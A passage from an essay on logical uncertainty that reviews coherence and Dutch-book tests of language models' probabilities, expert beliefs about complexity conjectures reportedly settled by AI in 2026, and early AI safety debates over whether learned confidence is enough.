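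They suspected a problem familiar from voting. If three texts rank three items as abc, bca and cab, then two of the three put a before b, two put b before c, and two put c before a. At most two of these claims can be true together, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 2. A model that gives each claim a probability of two-thirds is coherent, but one that leans towards the majority and gives each 80 per cent is incoherent, because its probabilities add up to 2.4.

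Betz and Richardson then had the models write texts expressing their current beliefs and trained them further on those texts. The models' beliefs became more coherent. When the models received new evidence, they also adjusted related beliefs roughly as Bayes' theorem requires, and self-training was important for keeping the beliefs coherent during these adjustments. This shows that word prediction can produce fairly coherent beliefs, but the language used here was far simpler than mathematics.

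*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy 2026) proves that perfect prediction of text can itself produce incoherent probabilities. Suppose half the training texts are by a writer who asserts a claim and half are by a writer who denies it. If the first wrote 80 per cent of the formal texts and the second wrote 80 per cent of the casual ones, a perfect predictor gives the claim a probability of 80 per cent when asked formally and 20 per cent when asked casually. A bettor can then buy a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for 20 cents, sell it for 80, and keep 60 cents whether or not the claim is true.

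The predictor's probabilities are correct for the texts, since style is evidence of who is writing, but a user's choice of style has no bearing on whether the claim is true. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the training never compares answers to the same question in different settings. The proof doesn't cover models trained further after learning to predict text, as current models are.

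### Chess positions and early forecasts

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) sought a way to find mistakes in systems whose answers people can't verify. One of their tests used Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. It isn't a language model, but its task is a clear example of logical uncertainty. The rules of chess determine the result of perfect play from any position, and the engine has to estimate that result without working it out.

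One test of the chess engine Leela used 200,000 positions without pawns, in which rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the result. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent, or about 180 positions. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions before answering made failures three to 6.6 times rarer. But deliberately searching for failures found up to nine times more large ones than random sampling did. A low failure rate on random questions is therefore weak evidence that a determined bettor could not find inconsistencies to exploit.

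The same paper tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on forecasts, using 380 questions with several variants. The table shows how often they broke a rule badly, by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a claim and its negation, this means the two probabilities added up to less than 80 or more than 120 per cent. The last column gives results when the researchers told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together.

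| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 told to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording makes no difference | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Forecasts of records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' theorem holds | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction nearly eliminated bad failures on negation but didn't help with the other rules. The apparent decline on Bayes' theorem amounted to only five of 51 questions, and the researchers didn't consider it significant. Random variation between answers accounted for less than a fifth of the bad failures on rewording.

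### Coherence and accuracy

Paleka and colleagues extended this work to ten rules and eight models, testing most of the models both with and without written reasoning. They used questions from forecasting sites and others based on news articles. All the outcomes came after the models' training, so they could compare coherence with accuracy. In the negation check, a pair of answers failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving a claim 50 per cent and its negation 60. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed on 58 per cent of the site questions and 52 per cent of the news questions.

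Less coherent models tended to forecast worse. With all ten rules combined, the correlation between the arbitrage measure and the Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.62 on the site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The best single predictor was the rule that the probability of P times the probability of Q given P should equal the probability of both P and Q, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. The negation rule was an unreliable predictor, with correlations of 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other.

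The models' general ability may explain part of the pattern. Their error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined figures for coherence.

Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on next-day returns for 100 stock-date pairs. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that can be built from them, such as "the return is in one of the middle two ranges". They asked each question in a fresh session. They then computed the largest guaranteed gain from any combination of bets on the 14 events, rather than checking chosen rules. By de Finetti's theorem, the probabilities are coherent if this gain is zero, and no further test of the same answers could show them to be incoherent, as Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality*.

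The average guaranteed gain ranged from 0.2 cents per $1 share for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the models ranked in a very similar order on both measures (rank correlation 0.91). Some models' training data may have included the actual returns, which could distort their accuracy scores but not the measure of coherence.

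The results also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once nearly eliminated its incoherence, while adding irrelevant remarks to the question, such as a layperson's gut feeling of 70 per cent, could increase it tenfold. The incoherence wasn't mainly random, since 95 per cent of the model's answers were identical in all five runs. The model can apparently apply the laws of probability when the prompt presents related claims together, but doesn't generate those claims unprompted. For questions about single days two, five and ten years ahead, the average gain was between 0.7 and 0.8 cents, which the researchers could measure without waiting for the outcomes.

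### Reasoning models and unproved claims

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested a Qwen reasoning model on two-step factual questions. An example would be "Where was the director of *Jaws* born?" Answering it takes one step to identify the director as Steven Spielberg and a second to recall where Spielberg was born, so confidence in the second step should be at least as high as confidence in the whole. The researchers asked each question 16 times and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed. On 31 per cent of questions, the model was more confident about the whole than about the second step alone. Sixteen answers give only a rough estimate of confidence, so some of these failures could be due to chance.

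When the same model stated its confidence as a percentage, the failure rate was only 4.9 per cent. But it gave nearly every answer a probability close to 100 per cent, and such probabilities satisfy this rule almost automatically. Matta and colleagues also found that common ways of improving calibration did not change the coherence failures.

A separate 2026 paper by Li, He and Li, also titled *Beyond Calibration*, shows how much the result depends on how one measures a model's confidence. The open model Qwen3.8-27B was tested on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, whose probabilities should add up to 100 per cent. The probabilities it computed for "yes" missed that total by 29 points on average, while the percentages it stated missed by 12. In 196 pairs, "no" was the more likely answer to both the statement and its negation. The paper also cites an experiment in which GPT-5 passed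 this check almost perfectly, so we may no longer learn much about the strongest models by testing the simplest rules.

These studies concern sport, elections, share prices and general knowledge, not unproved theorems. The paired theorems that Cheng and colleagues used to test a small model are closer to the subject, but the model judged them true or false and gave no probabilities. A mathematical version would be easy to set up. If infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, then infinitely many pairs differ by at most 6. A model that gave 95 per cent to the first claim and 90 to the second would let a bettor make a guaranteed 5 cents, even though neither claim has been proved. The results on share prices may not carry over to such claims, since coherence varied so much with the wording and subject of the questions.

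### Whether repairs make forecasts better

Coherent models forecast better, but Paleka and colleagues found that making GPT-4o mini's forecasts more coherent did not reliably make them more accurate. Their program took a question, generated related ones, and collected the model's forecasts. It then adjusted the forecasts to the consistent values that give the bettor the largest guaranteed gain, and returned the adjusted forecast for the original question. Repeating this up to four times made the forecasts more coherent under the rules the program used, but not reliably under other rules.

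This seems to conflict with a theorem. Dragonevskiy extends a 2009 result by Joel Predd and colleagues to show that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, by squared distance, lowers the total squared error no matter which claims are true. In the opening example, the nearest coherent probabilities are again 66.7, 56.7 and 23.3 per cent. If A and B are both true, the total squared error over the three claims falls from 0.890 to 0.887. If only A is true, it falls from 0.490 to 0.487.

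The theorem guarantees an improvement only for the three claims together, so the forecast for any one of them can get worse. If A is true, lowering its probability from 70 to 66.7 per cent raises its squared error from 0.09 to 0.11. Paleka and colleagues scored only the forecast for the original question, which has no such guarantee. The guaranteed improvement is also only about 0.003 over all three claims, so even a real benefit could be hard to detect.

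Training has had more success, at least with coherence. Andrews cites 2025 work in which Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that it also became more coherent, though they hadn't trained it for that. Dragonevskiy trained small models directly against a bettor and cut the bettor's guaranteed gain on negations about a hundredfold. In half the runs, however, the models settled on uninformative probabilities. Adding a reward for calibration fixed this without reducing accuracy. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, became almost perfectly coherent but also nearly certain about most claims, which Dragonevskiy regards as degeneration rather than good calibration.

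### From a few bets to every trader

Andrews notes that the logical induction criterion rests on the same principle as these tests. But the tests check for a guaranteed gain from a fixed set of claims at one moment, while the criterion covers every efficient trader over unlimited time. Andrews and Sarkar could search all bets on their 14 events because a day's return had only four possible ranges. For large collections of compound claims, deciding whether a set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Dragonevskiy therefore limits the bettor to a few related claims at a time and raises the limit in steps. Even with a higher limit, this bettor has to find a guaranteed gain at once, whereas a trader in logical induction can buy a share and wait years for a proof.

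A model can pass every test of this kind and still lose unlimited money to a trader who bets against its probabilities. Suppose that, for each of an endless list of distant digits of pi, the model gives "this digit is a 7" a probability of 20 per cent and the negation 80 per cent. The two add up to 100 per cent, so no bettor is guaranteed a gain on any digit. But if only 10 per cent of the digits are 7s, a trader can keep selling the model 20-cent contracts that pay $1 if the digit is a 7, and gain an average of 10 cents on each in the long run.

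Failing a test doesn't settle the matter either. A logical inductor may offer traders a guaranteed gain on a given day, as long as the total that any one trader can win stays limited. But by Diffractor's theorem, any model whose probabilities never change fails the criterion, even if those probabilities are perfectly coherent. The criterion therefore makes sense for language models only if their probabilities keep changing, as they might over a series of retrained models or for one model given more and more time to think. Such a sequence could satisfy the criterion in the long run even if this year's models are incoherent, because a logical inductor can have any prices at all for a finite number of days.

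## What happened to confident beliefs when AI settled open conjectures

Beliefs about a conjecture can be tested for coherence while it is open, but only a proof or a refutation shows whether a confident belief in it was right. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled hundreds of conjectures, and experts had already recorded their beliefs about some of them. These experts relied on arguments, analogies and experience, so the accuracy of their beliefs gives some idea of how well people handle logical uncertainty without a formal theory.

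### Hypotheses that a field had built on

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method takes n^1.99 steps, or any other fixed power of n below 2. All-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every pair of points in an n-point network. The textbook methods take about n³ steps, and the APSP hypothesis was that no smaller fixed power is enough.

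In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, using an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered and that they simplified and strengthened. The exponents fall from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2 per cent below n², so programs won't run noticeably faster. But the hypotheses ruled out any reduction in the exponents, and a research field had built on them.

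The field is fine-grained complexity, the study of exactly how much time problems need. Its main tool is the reduction, a way of turning one problem into another so that a faster method for the second gives a faster method for the first. If 3SUM is hard and reduces to a problem in geometry, the geometry problem is hard too. Researchers used reductions to explain why many problems had resisted improvement for decades. Both 3SUM and APSP reduce to a problem about triangles in networks, which many in the field regarded as one of their most reliably hard problems. Claude's algorithm solves a version of that problem quickly, and the same reductions turned it into faster methods for the others. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call this a great success for the field, because "the hypotheses were made to be tested". The reductions remain valid, but they no longer give any reason to think these problems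 are hard.

In a note written around 2024, Bill Gasarch, who writes a blog on complexity theory with Lance Fortnow, said that both hypotheses were widely believed and that he believed them too. It was not published until 2026, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The note also compares the evidence for them with the evidence for P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. In both cases, many people had looked for fast methods and failed. For P ≠ NP, Gasarch was more persuaded by the fact that a fast method for one such problem, satisfiability, would give fast methods for all of them. He knew of nothing comparable for 3SUM and wished there were something.

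Three weeks later, OpenAI refuted two more assumptions, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) and its strong version (SETH). Both were about how quickly problems like 3-SAT can be solved. A 3-SAT problem has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three variables to have a stated value. The task is to decide whether any assignment meets every condition, and trying them all takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under ETH, every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Under SETH, the possible saving over 2ⁿ shrinks towards nothing as the conditions include more variables. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) later gave its own algorithm, whose exponent drops below any fixed fraction of n once n is large enough.

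Experts had disagreed about SETH. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in it but that computer scientists would probably not disprove it in the near future. The refutation took another ten years, so his forecast may count as correct. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, had said publicly that he did not believe SETH, and he explained why in *MIT Complexity Theorist*, an interview that Peterman published before the refutation. Other problems of similar difficulty had faster methods, so Williams saw no reason why satisfiability should be special. He added that whether SETH was true hardly mattered to him, because assuming it was false gave him good ideas. He also recalled that Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose SETH, had deliberately called it a hypothesis and not a conjecture.

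Researchers had derived many other claims from ETH and SETH. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) points out that these claims may still be true. How much to believe them now depends on how much more likely they seemed than the hypothesis before it was refuted. Suppose you gave ETH 90 per cent and one of its consequences 95. The extra 5 points cover the case where ETH is false and the consequence is true. Once ETH is refuted, that case has 5 of the remaining 10 points, so the consequence falls to 50 per cent. Hardly anyone would have cared about the difference between 95 and 99 before the refutation, but if you had given the consequence 99 per cent, it would fall only to 90.

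### Beliefs that held, and one that did not

Other settled conjectures turned out as most experts expected. One was Leslie Valiant's conjecture VP ≠ VNP, which concerns two ways of combining a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc, and both extend to grids of any size. Determinants are easy to compute even for large grids, but Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute permanents grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Complexity theorists had seen this conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Anthropic and OpenAI each proved it on 23 November, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

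Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed another of these conjectures in 2009. It concerns formulas of limited complexity that take bits as input and always give a value between 0 and 1. They conjectured that if the value varies appreciably from one input to another, some single bit must have an appreciable effect on it. They showed that this would rule out a large class of quantum speedups, those for yes-or-no questions about mostly random data. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson writes that most researchers had never believed in those speedups, and that the proof bears out his prediction.

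The Riemann hypothesis says that the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one vertical line in the complex plane, apart from a simple list of exceptions. This limits how far the primes can stray from their expected frequency. Here too, the proof confirmed the conjecture.

The surprising result was about matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps by the usual method, and researchers had spent more than fifty years lowering the exponent to just under 2.372. It cannot go below 2, because the answer has n² entries. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues' "extreme confidence" that the best possible exponent was exactly 2. OpenAI proved in November that it is 9/4. Aaronson had been sceptical of his colleagues' confidence because nobody had a strong argument for 2, though he knew of no strong argument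 for a higher value either. On the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who gave the exponent 2 a probability of 95 per cent would score 0.90, and someone who gave it 50 per cent would score 0.25.

Ryan Williams told Peterman that new algorithms surprise complexity theorists all the time, whereas proofs that a problem is hard nearly always confirm what people expected. The refutations of 3SUM, APSP and ETH fit this pattern, as does the expected result that VP ≠ VNP. The matrix exponent is an exception, because its proof of hardness was a surprise.

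### A small and selected sample

These results don't show that experts are wrong about half the time, partly because few of them gave numbers. "Widely believed" could mean 80 per cent or 99, and a false belief held at 80 per cent would have been a much smaller mistake. Ryan Williams published estimates for a list of open questions in 2018, including 80 per cent for P ≠ NP. Fortnow replied in Computational Complexity (2018) that the remaining 20 per cent for P = NP was nearly 20 points too high. P versus NP is still open, and even an answer would hardly show which of them is the better forecaster. If we take Fortnow's figure for P ≠ NP to be 99 per cent, a proof that P ≠ NP would favour it over Williams's by a factor of only 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24.

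The failures were also not all independent. One algorithm refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, along with several related ones, and another refuted both ETH and SETH, so a forecaster who was confident in all four made closer to two mistakes than four.

More important, the settled conjectures are not typical of those that researchers believe. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that settled 372 major open problems. *Open No More* (Fortnow 2026) reports that this was under 10 per cent of the problems OpenAI had tried. If both figures refer to the same set of problems, more than 3,300 stayed open. Some conjectures are also easier to settle if they are false. Fortnow noted in 2018 that one algorithm is enough to show that a problem is easy, but showing that it is hard requires ruling out infinitely many.

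Suppose experts assign 95 per cent probability to each of 1,000 hypotheses about hardness, and exactly 950 are true. The experts are perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that an AI system can refute 40 per cent of the false hypotheses but prove only 2 per cent of the true ones. It produces 20 refutations and 19 proofs, so more than half the settled hypotheses turn out false. Anyone who looked only at these 39 would conclude that the experts were grossly overconfident. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

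The records also suffer from selection bias. Gasarch published the note about 3SUM because later events had made it out of date, and Aaronson described the colleagues' confidence from memory, after learning the answer. A fair test would need experts to write down probabilities in advance for a list of conjectures chosen by someone else, and the results would have to include all the conjectures that are still open.

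### Learning from a search that fails

Much of the confidence in the 3SUM conjecture came from failed attempts to find a faster algorithm. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, argued that researchers gain nothing by discarding all evidence short of proof. A failed search can be such evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the weight it should have.

Suppose you give a conjecture a 50 per cent chance of being true, and an AI system searches for a proof or a refutation. If the conjecture is true, the search has a 0.4 chance of finding a proof. If it is false, the search has a 0.1 chance of finding a refutation. The search finds neither. The chance that the conjecture is true and the search fails is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30. The chance that it is false and the search fails is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. The new probability that the conjecture is true is therefore 0.30/0.75, or 40 per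 cent. It falls because the search was more likely to prove a true conjecture than to refute a false one.

Someone has to supply the two chances, and the result depends entirely on them:

| Chance of a proof if true | Chance of a refutation if false | Probability after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 83% |

The last row resembles the 3SUM hypothesis, since hardly anyone expected a proof of it, while a single fast algorithm would refute it. If you started out 50 per cent confident in the hypothesis and thought researchers had a 40 per cent chance per decade of finding such an algorithm if it existed, you would be 82 per cent confident after three decades without one. If you thought the chance was 5 per cent per decade, you would be only 54 per cent confident.

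The lower figure may have been nearer the truth. Alman and Vassilevska Williams built on a matrix multiplication algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and an identity from the year before, so the main ingredients had been available since 1982. They had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. The calculation also treats each decade as an independent attempt. If researchers keep trying the same few techniques, the third decade of failure adds much less evidence than the first.

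Another search with a similar weakness concerned how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. Aubrey de Grey showed in 2018 that four are not enough, using a network of 1,581 points, and people then looked for a bigger network that would rule out five. In October OpenAI proved that five are not enough. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had assumed that OpenAI found such a network by a clever search, but the proof took an entirely different approach. Anyone who had treated the failure to find a network as evidence that five colours suffice would have become more confident in a false claim.

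A failed attempt at a proof can also be better evidence about the searcher than about the conjecture. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a staff member had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a long-standing result on how many of the zeros must lie on the critical line. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* commented that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. If Claude's chance of success was at most 1 per cent, its failure was no reason to doubt the hypothesis. The proof came three months later, from a search with a very different chance of success, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises as months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance.

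Past results alone don't give the two chances, because nobody knows how many of the conjectures were true. In the trial by Jenne and colleagues, the first pass over 200 recent conjectures gave 33 claimed proofs and 49 claimed counterexamples, leaving 118 open. If all the claims are correct and 100 of the 200 conjectures were true, then 67 of the open ones are true, or 57 per cent. If 120 were true, 87 of the open ones are, or 74 per cent. In both cases a failed search should raise confidence in a conjecture, the opposite of the first example, but the size of the increase depends on how many were true to begin with. Traders in a logical inductor could eventually learn such patterns from a long record of searches, though there is no guarantee of when.

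### Waiting for the proof

One reading of these events is that probabilities for mathematical claims no longer matter much, because a machine will soon supply the answer. On 1 September 2026, Fortnow and Gasarch agreed that it might be a while before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. OpenAI announced a solution to one a week later (Gasarch 2026, *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*). In January, Gasarch had also expected a proof of the unique games conjecture, another assumption in complexity theory, to be 10 to 20 years away (Gasarch 2026, *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*), but one was among the October results.

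Checking has also become faster. People once had to rely for years on a rough guess about whether a long proof was right. On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof by a different author, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof in about a day. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the intended statement, and several checkers verified the steps.

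However, those who decide to wait need to estimate how long. In early November, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, but he still believed that P versus NP needs techniques AI won't find on its own. Three weeks later, Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Both are estimates of what a search will find and when, so people who wait still face an uncertain question, though a different one.

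Some decisions can't wait until a conjecture is settled. Most encryption relies on the unproved assumption that certain problems are hard, and Aaronson expects AI to find algorithms that break some of the systems now in use. A bank choosing an encryption method today has to judge how likely each candidate is to be broken this way. Researchers also need probabilities to choose which problems to give AI, particularly when more than nine attempts in ten fail.

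A proof also often leaves related statements open. Anthropic's theorem on permanents shows that the number of operations needed must grow faster than any power of n, but the best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, and the true number could lie anywhere in the large gap between the two. The refutation of ETH reopened questions whose answers researchers had treated as all but known because they followed from ETH.

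For many questions about programs, we may not find a proof in time. Fortnow notes that if P equalled NP, one could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose proof is not too long. But when a program runs for 10³⁰ steps, there may be no proof of its result much shorter than the run itself. The time hierarchy theorem, a standard result in complexity theory, shows that for some slow programs, no much faster program gets every output right. A machine that could always quickly prove what such a program will output would be that faster program, so it cannot exist. A prover can exploit patterns in some of these outputs, but anyone who needs one of the others before the run ends has to settle for a probability.

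## The arguments that learned confidence is enough, and what they leave out

People act as if a language model's learned confidence is good enough more often than they argue that it is. Most of the relevant arguments predate today's models. They come from a dispute among AI safety researchers about whether to work out how an ideal reasoner would think or to train systems and study them.

### Why training might be enough

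Trained systems already handle a good deal of logical uncertainty. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy gave the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, in the discussion that followed his *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). Like the chess engine Leela, AlphaGo learned to estimate the result of perfect play without computing it, and nobody had to give it a theory of logical uncertainty first.

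Models that prove theorems must also choose among many possible next steps at each point in a long proof, and most of those steps don't lead to a proof. A model that finds such proofs is presumably good at guessing which steps will work, even if the percentages it states when asked are poor. The theorems of autumn 2026 are therefore strong evidence that models are good at this one kind of guess.

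The argument also has a theoretical version. If a trader could keep making money from a model's probabilities, the trader's strategy would exploit a pattern in the model's errors, and a powerful enough learner should find that pattern and correct it. With enough training, the model would end up close to a logical inductor, even if nobody aimed for one.

This argument is weak because training doesn't penalise every inconsistency a trader could exploit. A trader can profit from a price difference between A and "not not A" even if nobody ever settles A, but training on correct answers penalises a model for giving the two different probabilities only if someone settles A. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) makes the related point that learning to predict text rewards a model for matching regularities in its training data and doesn't enforce logical implications. Models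 may still learn the implications, but nothing guarantees it, and *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) found that the models of the time gave incoherent probabilities to claims whose truth was undetermined.

György, Lattimore and colleagues went further in *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025), arguing that statistical learning isn't enough for sound deduction because the best models still failed easy deductive problems. The proofs of autumn 2026 have made that evidence out of date. But no program can check a probability for an unproved claim the way Lean checks a proof, so the lack of guarantees is a bigger worry for learned confidence than for proofs.

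Trained models do not yet give the best probabilities that a feasible method could. The model that forecast its own success on conjectures in geometric analysis would have scored better by answering 50 per cent every time. Someone who defends learned confidence can therefore make only the weaker claim that these probabilities are good enough and improving.

### Dewey's assessment

Dewey's essay makes the fullest early case that researchers could do without the formal theory. It discusses what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, a programme to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. The programme included logical uncertainty, decision theory and other problems that Soares had set for MIRI.

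Dewey doubted that complete axiomatic descriptions would fit the first advanced AI systems, and he knew of no case in which anyone had used one to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The nearest candidates were AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he thought this was a much weaker case for the programme than MIRI's. One might in theory describe a neural network that learns to predict its inputs as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor, but the description might be too remote from the network's workings to help anyone see how the network could fail. Calling a language model an approximate logical inductor could be unhelpful for the same reason.

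Paul Christiano favoured learning for a related reason. In *Learning and logic*, he argued that logic is a good language for stating a problem but often a terrible one for thinking about it, and that a learner should be free to find its own representation. Given a set of facts about the order of X, Y and Z, for example, a sensible reasoner would place the three on a line and read off the answers instead of storing every inequality as a separate sentence. Christiano also wasn't sure that any clean theory of logical uncertainty existed.

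Dewey was most impressed by the alternative of having AI systems learn from people how to reason. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, so it could reach a harmful decision only through a chain of steps that people had endorsed. The system would learn people's rules of thumb and sanity checks along with any formal methods they use. It would also learn to be cautious and consult people when a situation was unfamiliar or it had little confidence that they would approve.

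In mathematics, this would mean learning from people who are good at judging how far to trust a conjecture. The skill evidently exists. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which describes the problems facing an agent inside the world it reasons about, observes that human mathematicians seem to have no more trouble with mathematical uncertainty than with any other kind.

But current reasoning models didn't learn most of their mathematics this way. Their training rewards correct final answers even if a mathematician wouldn't endorse the steps, so Dewey's argument supports their confidence less than it may seem to. People are also imperfect teachers. Experts rarely attach numbers to their beliefs, and a model that had copied complexity theorists in 2025 would have been very sure that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2. Search is another difficulty. According to *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's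 research agenda*, Christiano acknowledged that ALBA, his proposal for aligning learned systems, doesn't cover systems that rely on hard-to-learn forms of thinking, such as search and logic.

Dewey gave about a 20 per cent chance that a mature version of MIRI's programme would significantly help researchers build aligned AI, if they did relatively little other alignment research. He lowered this to around 10 per cent after allowing for the alternatives, including learning from people. The 10 per cent is for the whole programme's value to AI safety, including its work on decision theory, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that a theory of logical uncertainty will prove useful.

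Dewey made an exception for logical uncertainty, one of two topics he said might prove necessary for making learned systems reliable. He thought this unlikely, but saw it as the main way parts of the programme could become prerequisites for learning from people. He also wanted funders to support enough of the work to find out if he was wrong, partly because few others would pay for it.

### Soares's reply

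Nate Soares answered in the comments that MIRI wasn't working on logical uncertainty to prevent some particular failure. He argued that any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will face both logical and empirical uncertainty, and that developers who understand only the empirical side will have to rely more on guesswork. He compared the mistakes MIRI feared to a small decision in the design of the C programming language in the early 1970s. Its designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording the length, and decades later this was still a major source of security flaws.

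On the lack of precedents, Soares thought AIXI was a poor test because it combined ideas the field already used. He thought the theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better tests. Researchers find Bayesian justifications useful in machine learning even though practical systems don't do the full Bayesian calculation, and Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way.

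This is a fair answer to the complaint that a formal ideal wouldn't describe a neural network. The Dutch book tests of language models are an example of what Soares had in mind. The people who run them don't assume that the model is a coherent reasoner, but they use the theory to decide which failures to look for. However, that theory is de Finetti's, which was about eighty years old when Soares wrote, and logical induction has yet to provide a comparable example.

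Another participant in the discussion compared MIRI's programme to temporal logic, which engineers use to state what a program with several simultaneous processes must do, for example that a process which requests a resource will eventually get it. Temporal logic is useful even though it leaves out most of what matters about a program, such as its speed and memory use. The comparison fits logical induction rather well, because its guarantees also hold "eventually", with no deadline. But nobody knows how to check a trained network against the logical induction criterion the way engineers can check a design against a temporal logic requirement.

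The later history partly supports both sides. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, wrote in August 2026 that events had vindicated the bet on reaching very general AI without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Ngo thinks both camps had overlooked the possibility that a theory of intelligence might help people align neural networks built without one. An early contributor to agent foundations (the study of idealised agents, which includes logical induction) disagreed in a comment on an earlier essay in the same series. The commenter saw little connection between agent foundations and the AI systems now under development, and valued the field as extremely enjoyable mathematics and philosophy.

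Others there argued about whether intelligence is too complicated for theories like those of physics. One reply was that people could have said the same about motion before Newton, or about life before Darwin. These examples show that a subject can look messy and still have a simple theory, but both come from fields where one was found, so they don't show that reasoning has one too.

Yudkowsky (2016) worried that nobody could test such disagreements until it was too late. Simple learning systems might show faults, one side would expect more predictive power to cure them, and there might be no time to find out. Tests have since shown that learning can produce a first-rate mathematician. It is harder to test whether that mathematician's confidence deserves trust when nobody can check it, and five kinds of case show why.

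### How much a partial result should count

Suppose a model gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 97 per cent, reads that the bound on the gap has fallen from 246 to 240, and moves to 98 per cent. Its odds have risen from about 32:1 to 49:1, so it has treated the new bound as about one and a half times as likely to appear if the conjecture is true as if it is false. If the improvement came from refining a technique that can never bring the gap down to 2, it might have been almost as likely either way, and the model should hardly have moved. Because the conjecture is still open, there is no known answer to use in correcting the model.

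The best reply is that developers could train models on past conjectures that mathematicians have since settled. They could hide everything written after a certain date, ask for the model's confidence before and after each partial result, and reward accuracy. The autumn of 2026 alone added hundreds of cases. This training would probably teach a model roughly how much evidence partial results provide on average. However, settled conjectures are not typical, and developers would have to make sure that the model hadn't already read how they were settled.

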